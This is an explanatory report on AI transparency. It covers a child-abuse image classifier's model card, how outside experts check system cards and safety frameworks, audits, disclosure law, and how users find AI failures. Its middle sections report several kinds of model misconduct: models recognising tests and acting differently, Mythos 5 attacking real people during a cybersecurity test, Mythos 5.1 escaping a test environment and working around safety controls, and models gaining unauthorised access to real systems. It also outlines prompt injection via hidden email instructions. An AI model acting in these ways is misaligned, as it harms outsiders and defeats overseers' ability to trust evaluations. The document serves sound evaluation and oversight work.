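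The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common abuse images are. The low threshold catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. With the same classifier, 99.9% of flags would be right in a test where half the images show abuse, but only 8% would be right on this website. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises OpenAI's card for explaining this difference between test results and real traffic. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it.

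OpenAI also tested the classifier on images its users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many that showed abuse. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find about 200, so reviewers would see about 320 harmless images instead of 800.

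Early customers also reported results. Reviewers at the AI company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures don't show that the classifier worked better at fal, because fal measured confirmed images among high-confidence flags only, while invideo AI measured bans. A new customer would learn more from testing the classifier on its own uploads.

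### What the card reveals about missed children

The card's most serious warning is in its subgroup results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. ROOST adds that the classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not tested it on video.

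A safety team can use these results to predict and locate failures, but it may struggle to prevent them. It cannot lower the threshold only for images of Black children, because it does not know which uploads show them. It could lower the threshold for all images and hire more reviewers, or add another method of detection. François and colleagues recommend building extra safeguards around known weaknesses. Video is easier to handle, because the team can recognise video files and keep using another tool for them.

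Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate why the classifier misses more images of Black children and to show that the classifier has improved. They also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so results by skin tone might be more useful. The gap in missed images might be larger or smaller on a real website if its images differ from those in the test.

A team also cannot tell whether another product would protect these children better, because other developers have not published comparable results. A team that rejects OpenAI's classifier for its disclosed weakness could end up choosing one with a larger, undisclosed weakness. François and colleagues argue that such rejections discourage companies from publishing first. They propose that a trusted organisation keep a secure set of verified images and test every developer's classifier on it, without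 giving developers access to the images. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun research on the accuracy of these tools.

Some companies worry that publishing weaknesses would help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that websites should combine several protections so that no single gap is enough to avoid detection. This is a good argument for telling safety teams about weaknesses, but it does not show how much detail everyone else should see.

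The commentators are well qualified but not neutral. Camille François, ROOST's founding president, and Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, helped write both articles. The figures on the classifier's accuracy also come mainly from OpenAI. The card contains much of what a safety team needs to choose a threshold and plan its reviews, but it had been public for only eight days when Rodriguez and colleagues praised it. No one has yet reported whether teams that read it catch more abuse or waste less of their reviewers' time than teams that don't.

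## Whether outside experts can check safety claims from system cards

Leading developers publish enough in system cards for outside experts to spot many weak or ambiguous safety claims, but seldom enough to confirm that a model is safe. Safety institutes, auditors and university scientists understand most of the technical terms that put other readers off. To check a claim, they also have to know how the company ran the test and whether the result is likely to hold outside the test.

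### Comparing cards from different companies

In early September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released new models within days of each other. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to fit the most useful findings about each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card, so that people could compare models side by side.

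The experts had 22 model and system cards to read. These contained about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. xAI published its first extensive card only in August 2026, for Grok 4.6.

The companies also allocate space in their cards differently. Anthropic's September card has 49 pages on alignment, which is whether the model behaves as people intend, and 27 on the model's own welfare. Health care and performance in different languages get about two pages each. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card two days later, which Free Systems' online index lists at 28,000 words. OpenAI's card includes tests of how the model treats users under 18, in six areas such as self-harm and eating disorders.

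Two companies' results on the same subject may not be comparable. Both Anthropic and OpenAI call their September models their most robust yet against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions to override the ones an AI should follow. Each company is comparing the model with its own earlier ones, so a buyer cannot tell which is safer. Both also report an outside test of these attacks, which would be a better basis for comparison if the versions and settings matched.

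Test settings often differ, as Campsie and colleagues found. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model alone, without the extra safeguards in its products. For each test, Anthropic chose either Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards, or Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer. The difficulty of the questions varies too. OpenAI built one test set from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A 5% error rate that might be reassuring on such a test could be alarming in everyday conversations.

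Comparing models from the same company over time is also hard. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models did too well on them, and the scores it lists for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Experts can see the correction in OpenAI's dated change log, but anyone relying on a copy from release day would have the wrong figures.

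The trading cards are much quicker to read. According to Astra's card, the model's business-process tests "still leave substantial work unfinished", but a manager would have to go back to the original documents to find out which processes the model left unfinished.

### What an expert needs to know about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 questions about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list sets out what a report should contain for outsiders to judge a test's result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Companies base important claims on such tests. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop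 a new one.

| Subject | Example of what STREAM asks | Why a reader needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which result would rule the danger out? | A score means little without a threshold |
| Test design | How many questions were there, and who marked them? | A short or badly marked test is unreliable |
| Effort | Which version did the company test, and how hard did it try to get good answers? | A low score may reflect poor instructions or active safeguards |
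| Results | How uncertain is the score? | A small difference may be due to chance |
| Comparison | How did human experts do? | 60% could be far above or below an expert's score |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion? | Otherwise, a company could explain away any result |

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave out details that could help an attacker, show them instead to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

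In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. No single test involves all 28 STREAM questions, because some apply only to human grading and others only to automated grading. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly covered 11 of the 20 relevant questions. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

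The companies could improve by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 questions, at least one report gave a full or partial answer. But none of the three reports included a sample test question, a full account of how the company tried to get the model's best performance, or an explanation of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were scoring companies against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. To limit bias, two of them independently rated most tests, and they invited the companies to object. They picked unusually detailed reports, so other companies would probably have scored lower. The scores are a weak guide to late-2026 cards, since Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed.

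A high STREAM score, like a high completeness score in Evaluation Cards, does not mean that a test is good. STREAM also omits conflicts of interest, which *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), includes among its minimum disclosures. Nobody in the study asked biologists to judge a model's danger from the reports, so it shows what information experts had but not whether they would reach the right conclusion.

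### Accurate scores that could mislead

Reed and colleagues give two examples of how a correct figure can mislead readers. In one, OpenAI's o3 report included a test on solving problems in virology experiments. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at this. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question, which may have hidden an improvement. When the test's creators later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators recommended this harder format only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI could not have warned readers that it had departed from the recommendation.

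The second example is the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models and showed that it did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. That result is much more worrying than the gain over earlier models, though the comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who took the virology test in a harder format.

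Experts can catch such problems if they know the test well or can find other results for it. Private tests are harder to check. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test of 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

### Working through one safety claim

STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think much of it applies to other dangers. It applies well to OpenAI's claim about prompt injection. Suppose the housing office lets an AI agent read tenants' emails, and someone sends an email with hidden instructions to forward other tenants' addresses. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such indirect attacks in an in-house test, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. At those rates, about 2 in 1,000 attacks would succeed, down from about 38.

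| Question | What OpenAI's card supports | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| What is the threat? | Instructions in outside material that turn an agent away from its user's request | The simulated attacks resemble those that criminals would use |
| How did OpenAI build the test? | It used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which it described in an earlier card | The attacks were numerous and varied enough |
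| How did it score the model? | By the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged per query | The scoring caught every successful attack |
| What is the comparison? | An earlier model's score | Both models faced the same attacks with the same settings |
| What would have changed the conclusion? | OpenAI does not specify this | OpenAI would have reported a disappointing result just as clearly |

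An expert can reasonably conclude that Astra is much better than the earlier model at resisting OpenAI's own attacks. Whether it would do as well against other people's attacks is less certain, because OpenAI also used an automated attacker to train the model, which may have learned to resist that attacker better than others. To account for this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help from a model, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training. For prompt injection, it also commissioned tests from an outside company, Gray Swan, and these tests are better evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

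The per-query average also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The housing manager would need to know how many hostile emails to expect before she could decide whether 99.79% was good enough.

### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave in ordinary use. If the model recognises the test and behaves differently, an accurate report of the result can still mislead. This is a growing problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

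If a model behaves well in all 1,000 cases of a test, an expert can normally be fairly confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if the model identified 960 of those cases as likely tests, and only the other 40 are a fair sample of its ordinary behaviour, the expert can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

The loss of evidence may be smaller, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Experts therefore need to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behaviour, and there is little published about this. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos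 5.1. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it counts only cases where the awareness affected what the model did. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Models can behave worse, as well as better, when they suspect a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. Other companies' models did similar things. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

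Zvi Mowshowitz, whose reviews of system cards are often book-length, raises a broader doubt in *Claude Mythos*, which is about an earlier model. A very capable model has every incentive to look well behaved, so a report on its behaviour reveals little about how deep the good behaviour goes, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

### Failures that outsiders would not have known about

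System cards still include many problems that outsiders could not have found themselves. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in a test environment to read files outside it. It also found rare cases of the model working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million. It reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

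Outside experts can use the failures a company admits in a system card to decide what to investigate. They can usually trust these admissions more than favorable claims, because a company has little reason to invent failures. But the company may have missed or left out other failures.

A company can easily miss incidents involving its own models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been set up wrongly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search overlooked some transcripts, and that a fourth case came to light while the company was gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic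 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without the company's disclosures, an outside expert reading its system cards could not have known about any of the four cases. The fourth case also suggests that preparing for outside scrutiny can help a company find its own mistakes.

### What auditors need beyond public documents

Brundage, Dreksler and 46 co-authors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that if experts cannot check safety claims from published documents, they need access to unpublished ones. They point out that public information rarely establishes the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

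They propose audits in which independent specialists verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. Depending on the audit, the specialists might interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and records of its decisions. For OpenAI's prompt injection claim, an auditor with such access could inspect the attacks, check the scoring and ask whether the company had run other tests with worse results.

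The paper describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

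Publishing everything would be a poor substitute for audits, because full details could help people steal or misuse a model and could expose legitimate trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some auditors could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Financial auditors already handle confidential records in a similar way.

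Under this arrangement, the housing manager would not have to read 200 pages, but she would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That trust would be misplaced if auditors depended on the companies for their income or had too little expertise. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. It also recommends exploring other ways to pay for audits. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its model, so its conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing, but this does not undermine their point about what public documents leave out.

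### Whether companies announce changes to their safety rules

An expert who reads that a model is below a danger threshold also needs to know whether the threshold has changed. Leading developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Twelve developers published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of their frameworks that he could retrieve.

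Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would trigger it. For the eight revisions that had an account from the company, he then checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of the change.

| What the company's account revealed | Material changes | Share |
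|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |
| All | 392 | 100% |

The study's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the second and third rows. Companies said nothing at all about 30% of changes. xAI made all four of the other revisions and published no account of them.

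Some changes would be easy to miss. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", without a number, which made it harder to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. The announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened", so an expert who read only that might think the threshold had become clearer.

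Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so this figure does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. Counting the additions as changes lowers the share to about 48%. In the eight revisions with accounts of what changed, those accounts left out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that companies hid the weakenings on purpose, since the people who write the accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

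The rates depend on judgement. A Claude model first classified the changes, other Claude models repeated parts of the work, and Zhu settled the disagreements, but no other person classified the changes independently. The models often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Counting sections instead of individual commitments lowered the silent share from 64% to 49%. The finding that accounts leave out important changes is firmer than the percentages, because anyone can check his examples against the published texts.

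A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries left out two of them.

### What the law makes public and what goes to officials

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require some disclosure. The California law's main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to following it.

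| | Public | Officials only |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The safety framework; any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification; a report on each new model, with summaries of tests for catastrophic risk and of outsiders' involvement | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, but only where publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework; updates within five business days, with a changelog; full reports on models; reports of serious incidents |

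SB 53 lets companies remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. From 2027, California officials must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents reported to them.

Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it changes, so a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying the promises it has weakened. He wants both sets of rules to require such a list, which a marked-up copy would largely provide.

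European officials can check more than other experts because the full reports they receive on models must include random samples of each relevant test's inputs and outputs. A university biologist could not have found even one sample question in the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined.

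## Failures found by users through their own testing

People who can't see a company's test questions can still ask the system their own. Ordinary users do this all the time, often by accident, and have found some well-known failures of AI products this way. They are good at noticing failures because they use a system in situations its developers never thought to test. They have more trouble establishing how often a failure happens, on which inputs, and why.

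### What people notice in everyday use

Researchers call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) mentions Apple Card holders who uncovered gender bias in credit limits and YouTubers who reported that the site was cutting off advertising income from LGBTQ videos. Expert auditors can miss such problems if they lack the relevant experience or if a problem arises only in circumstances they can't simulate. Users are less organised, however. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), people investigating a system together may not even share a consistent goal.

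DeVos and colleagues had 23 everyday users each spend about an hour looking for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days, 22 of them kept a diary of harmful behaviour in any system they used. They filed 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching, and some participants later discussed the reports in workshops. Participants also found problems the researchers had missed. For example, the researchers had chosen "wedding" as a search because the results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, but many participants also noticed that the pictures left out disabled people.

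The number of reports is weak evidence of how often people notice such things unprompted, because the researchers asked for them and paid $5 each for up to six. Only 84 of the reports contained any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was responsible. Ten participants found it hard to know whether a bias was there, and one admitted having no solid evidence, "just a feeling". In one workshop, people discussing YouTube's recommendations realised they would need to know the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was on.

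Participants also disagreed about what counted as a failure. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. A garbled rent figure is easier to judge, because users can check it against a recording of what the tenant said.

Google Images made patterns easier to see by showing many results at once. A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so a user who asks it to draw an engineer and gets a man learns almost nothing about how often it draws engineers as women.

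### How a complaint about Twitter became a measured pattern

In autumn 2020, a Canadian student named Colin Madland noticed that Twitter's photo previews kept showing his face and cropping out a darker-skinned colleague, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Twitter used a model to score points in each picture by how likely people were to look there first, then cropped around the highest-scoring point.

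Other users tested Twitter's image preview by posting very tall pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, so that the preview could show only one of them. The most famous picture paired Barack Obama with Senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell. The test was clever, but one picture could not establish a pattern. An unbiased model would still show the white face about half the time, so if thousands of people tried one picture each and posted the results that shocked them, many posts would appear to show bias.

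The researcher Vinay Prabhu tested Twitter's image cropping on 92 pictures built from a database of standardised portraits. Gizmodo reported that Twitter chose the Black face in 52 of them, or 57%. With so few pictures, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 67%, so the test could not rule out a slight preference in either direction. Twitter had also tested the model before launch and reported no evidence of racial or gender bias, but users had no document to compare with what they were seeing. Twitter conceded in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that it should have published its method at the time.

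Twitter's own researchers then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They sorted photos of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they joined 10,000 random pairs of photos and recorded which face the model selected. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reports a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, meaning the model selected the white person about 54% of the time, and an 8% departure in favour of women.

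No individual user could have established this by posting pictures, because a tester needs about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 54% to 46%. The researchers could run the model directly, had labelled photos, and knew how to calculate margins of error. But their margin of one percentage point applies only to their collection of celebrity photos, and one of the four groups contained just 213 photos.

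The cause is less certain. When the researchers had the model score each photo separately instead of in pairs, its preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suggest that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in their photos, which would also explain why Prabhu's pictures, with their white backgrounds, gave the opposite result. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a later study by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, makes this explanation less convincing. It used the same database of portraits, with a white patch between the two faces, and Twitter's model chose the white face in 1,395 of 2,000 mixed pairs, or 70%. The study also found that changing the shape, lighting or background of the pictures could greatly change the results, so no single percentage describes how the model treated people.

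### What the users' examples revealed

Users also complained that previews sometimes showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 tall photos of each gender and found that the crop missed the head in at most three per hundred, usually because the model had picked out something like a number on a sports shirt. They concluded that the model did not seem to favour women's bodies.

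Prabhu and colleagues examined the pictures users had posted. Most were tall, full-length photos from red-carpet events, with company logos on the wall behind. The team collected 336 photos of women matching this description, and Twitter's crop focused on the body in 138 of them, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Cropping models from Google and Apple almost never made this mistake on the same photos.

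The model usually focused on a logo or an accessory that happened to be level with the woman's body. Users had therefore noticed a real failure, but many were probably wrong about its cause. They suspected that the model had learned to focus on women's bodies as some men do. Their examples were still the best clue to where the failure occurred. Twitter's sample of celebrities contained too few red-carpet photos to reveal it. The 41% figure applies only to photos like these, which the team chose because they resembled known failures.

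### Why a few attempts mislead

Chatbots are harder to test than a cropping tool. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that slight rewording can also change the answer. Users often don't account for either.

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe by writing instructions for it in ordinary English. The software they used, BotDesigner, included a screen for testing instructions systematically, but nobody used that screen. According to a summary by Chuniversiteit, a website about software research, participants tried to fix errors without fully understanding them. Most decided that an instruction worked after one good reply, and many abandoned one after it had failed once or twice. Testing so little leaves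 failures undiscovered and leads people to discard instructions that might usually have worked.

All ten participants got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted, so they were much better at changing its behaviour than at checking it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which misunderstood many instructions that models in late 2026 follow easily. Ten people are also too few to show how common these habits are.

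People may also not consider that their own wording caused a bad answer. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people using AI assistants to get help with software. Some didn't seem to realise that their wording affected the quality of the answers, and one thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Users who don't know that wording matters can't tell whether the model is weak or their question left out something important. Asking again in different words would often help them find out.

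Even a careful user needs to run more tests than most people would. Suppose the housing manager wants to know whether a transcription tool garbles 5% of calls, which she could accept, or 20%, which she could not. She picks calls at random, checks the transcripts and rejects the tool if it garbles at least a set number of them.

| Calls checked | Reject the tool if it garbles at least | Chance of rejecting a tool that garbles 5% | Chance of accepting a tool that garbles 20% |
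|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 5% |

With five calls, she has a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors from the bad tool, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. She needs 50 calls to keep both risks at or below 5%. The calls also have to be different, because running one recording through the tool 50 times would show only how it handles that recording.

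She can manage with far fewer if she suspects where the problem is. If a tool gets 92.4% of all calls right but only 60% of those in accent B, five random calls would include at least one error about 33% of the time, while five calls in accent B would include one about 92% of the time. This is one reason users can find failures that developers miss. They don't need to test everything if they already know from experience what to try. But she can't work out the overall failure rate from a few errors on calls chosen this way.

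Testing by individuals becomes less useful as models improve. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a user needs 14 attempts at a failure rate of 20%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%. A 1% failure rate could still affect 100 callers at an office that handles 10,000 calls.

### Collecting reports from many users

A failure that is rare for any one user can still happen often across all users. If 1,000 people each use a system once and it fails 1% of the time, about ten of them will see a failure, and someone then has to collect what they saw.

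*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure report as a short description, in a user's own words, of how or why an AI went wrong, such as a smartwatch miscounting steps on a treadmill. Unlike a single software bug report, which can lead an engineer to the faulty line of code, a single failure report may describe a random mistake, so developers need many reports of the same problem before they can call it a pattern.

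The researchers trained a model to detect whether people in photos were wearing glasses, as a passport office might. The model was over 99% accurate on test photos. They paid online workers to describe why it had failed on particular pictures, and found that full sentences captured details that short tags missed. They then built Deblinder, a program that maps the reports so that similar descriptions appear close together. A developer can notice a cluster, write down a suspected failure mode and check it by finding similar pictures or editing existing ones.

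The developer has to check users' reports because people report failures and not successes. If 40 people report that the model missed their glasses when they were outdoors, the model might be weak on outdoor photos, or outdoor photos might be very common. To tell which, the developer has to find out how often the model gets outdoor photos right.

Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder and found consistent failures and evidence for them. When the researchers retrained the model with extra data on those failures, it improved. The study is good evidence that lay people's descriptions can help professionals locate failures. It doesn't show that lay people could have located them on their own, since the practitioners did the grouping and checking.

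Failure reports also require users to understand the input and see the output. Most people can tell whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses, but a tenant can't report a mistake in a transcript he never sees.

### Tools that group a model's errors

Software can also look for patterns in a model's errors without relying on complaints. A slice discovery algorithm starts with test images and a record of which ones the model got wrong. It converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. It then finds groups of similar images that the model often got wrong. The algorithm doesn't identify what the images in a group have in common, so a person has to look at them and suggest, for instance, that the model misses stop signs in the snow.

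*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's hypotheses about where a model fails were right. Fifteen participants looked at groups of 20 images and described where they thought a model that recognises everyday objects did badly. Some groups came from Domino and PlaneSpot, two of the best tools of the time, and others were random selections of the model's errors. The participants produced 180 hypotheses.

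To check each one, the researchers found up to 40 new images that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They compared this with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object:

gap = accuracy on typical images − accuracy on images matching the description

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was larger than a set threshold. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, "stop signs in the snow" would count as correct if the model found 70% of stop signs in general but only 45% of those in the snow.

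The tools helped participants locate failures, as participants were more likely to form correct hypotheses with them than with random errors. However, participants often interpreted the same group differently, and the number of images that matched a participant's description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct.

This last result is surprising because a group with an obvious theme looks like a discovery, but it can mislead. Suppose a tool presents 20 missed stop signs, all in the snow. If the dataset contains 40 snowy stop signs, the model misses half of them and snow is a serious problem. If it contains 400, the model misses only 5%, which may be no worse than in sunshine. The user sees the same 20 pictures in both cases. Anyone who believes they have found a pattern should therefore test it on new examples, including ones the model may get right, before avoiding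 the product or asking the developer to fix it.

Johnson and colleagues note that few earlier studies had checked whether people's descriptions were accurate. Some had assumed a group was useful if people could describe it easily. Johnson and colleagues' own test is small and covers only images of familiar objects, so it is weak evidence about how well such tools would work for a chatbot's answers.

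### What running a test requires

A user who wants to go beyond a few attempts needs several things. The table shows what they would mean for the housing manager.

| Requirement | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| Access | A trial of the same version and settings that the office would buy |
| Money | Fees for the tool and wages for whoever checks the transcripts |
| Code | None for 50 recordings uploaded by hand, but a short program for 5,000 |
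| Test cases | Recordings that resemble future calls, including enough from each accent |
| A way to grade answers | A person who listens to each call, and a written rule for what counts as a serious error |

Current AI models can write a short test program, so coding is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Grading usually takes the most work. If checking one call takes ten minutes, checking 50 takes more than eight hours. A user could have another AI check the transcripts, but would first have to compare some of its verdicts with their own, since automated judges can pass work that people reject.

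Testing AI on longer tasks costs much more. Running the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index at the full budget of $50 each would cost $12,000, before paying anyone to judge the results. Few small businesses could justify that, but they could try three or four of their own past jobs and look closely at what went wrong.

Access to a system is the hardest requirement for testing it when people are affected by the system but don't use it. Twitter's users could test the cropping model because anyone could post a picture. The tenant can't run his own call through the office's software, even if his suspicions are well founded.

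### Tests that people can write without programming

Some tools try to remove the technical obstacles. *ChainForge* (2023) presents a toolkit in which users connect boxes on a screen to send many versions of a prompt to one or more models and compare the answers. This makes it easier to run 50 attempts instead of two, but users still have to choose sensible prompts and decide which answers are wrong.

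Another tool, IndieLabel, helps with those decisions. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built it because expert auditors can test only for problems they think of (*End-User Audits*, 2022). The researchers tried it on Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic online comments are. A user rates a small sample of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how they would rate many more. It then shows where the predicted ratings differ most from Perspective's scores, so the user can look for a pattern, collect examples and write a report.

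Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used the software. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reports that they found the same problems experts had already identified and others nobody had flagged. For example, they found that Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and penalised slurs that some communities have reclaimed. This is the strongest evidence that ordinary users can find failures themselves if software does the sampling and counting.

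IndieLabel can mispredict a user's ratings, and the user might then blame Perspective for a disagreement that doesn't exist. Users can guard against this by reading the comments themselves before reporting a problem. People also disagree about what is toxic, so one person's report shows that Perspective doesn't match their judgement, not necessarily that Perspective is wrong. A moderator would want to know whether others in the affected community agree.

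Tools like IndieLabel are unusual. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for developing and using AI responsibly and found that most were for designers and developers and few were for users or the communities AI affects. Only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. That figure overstates how many were tested in practice, because the review accepted hypothetical case studies as a check.
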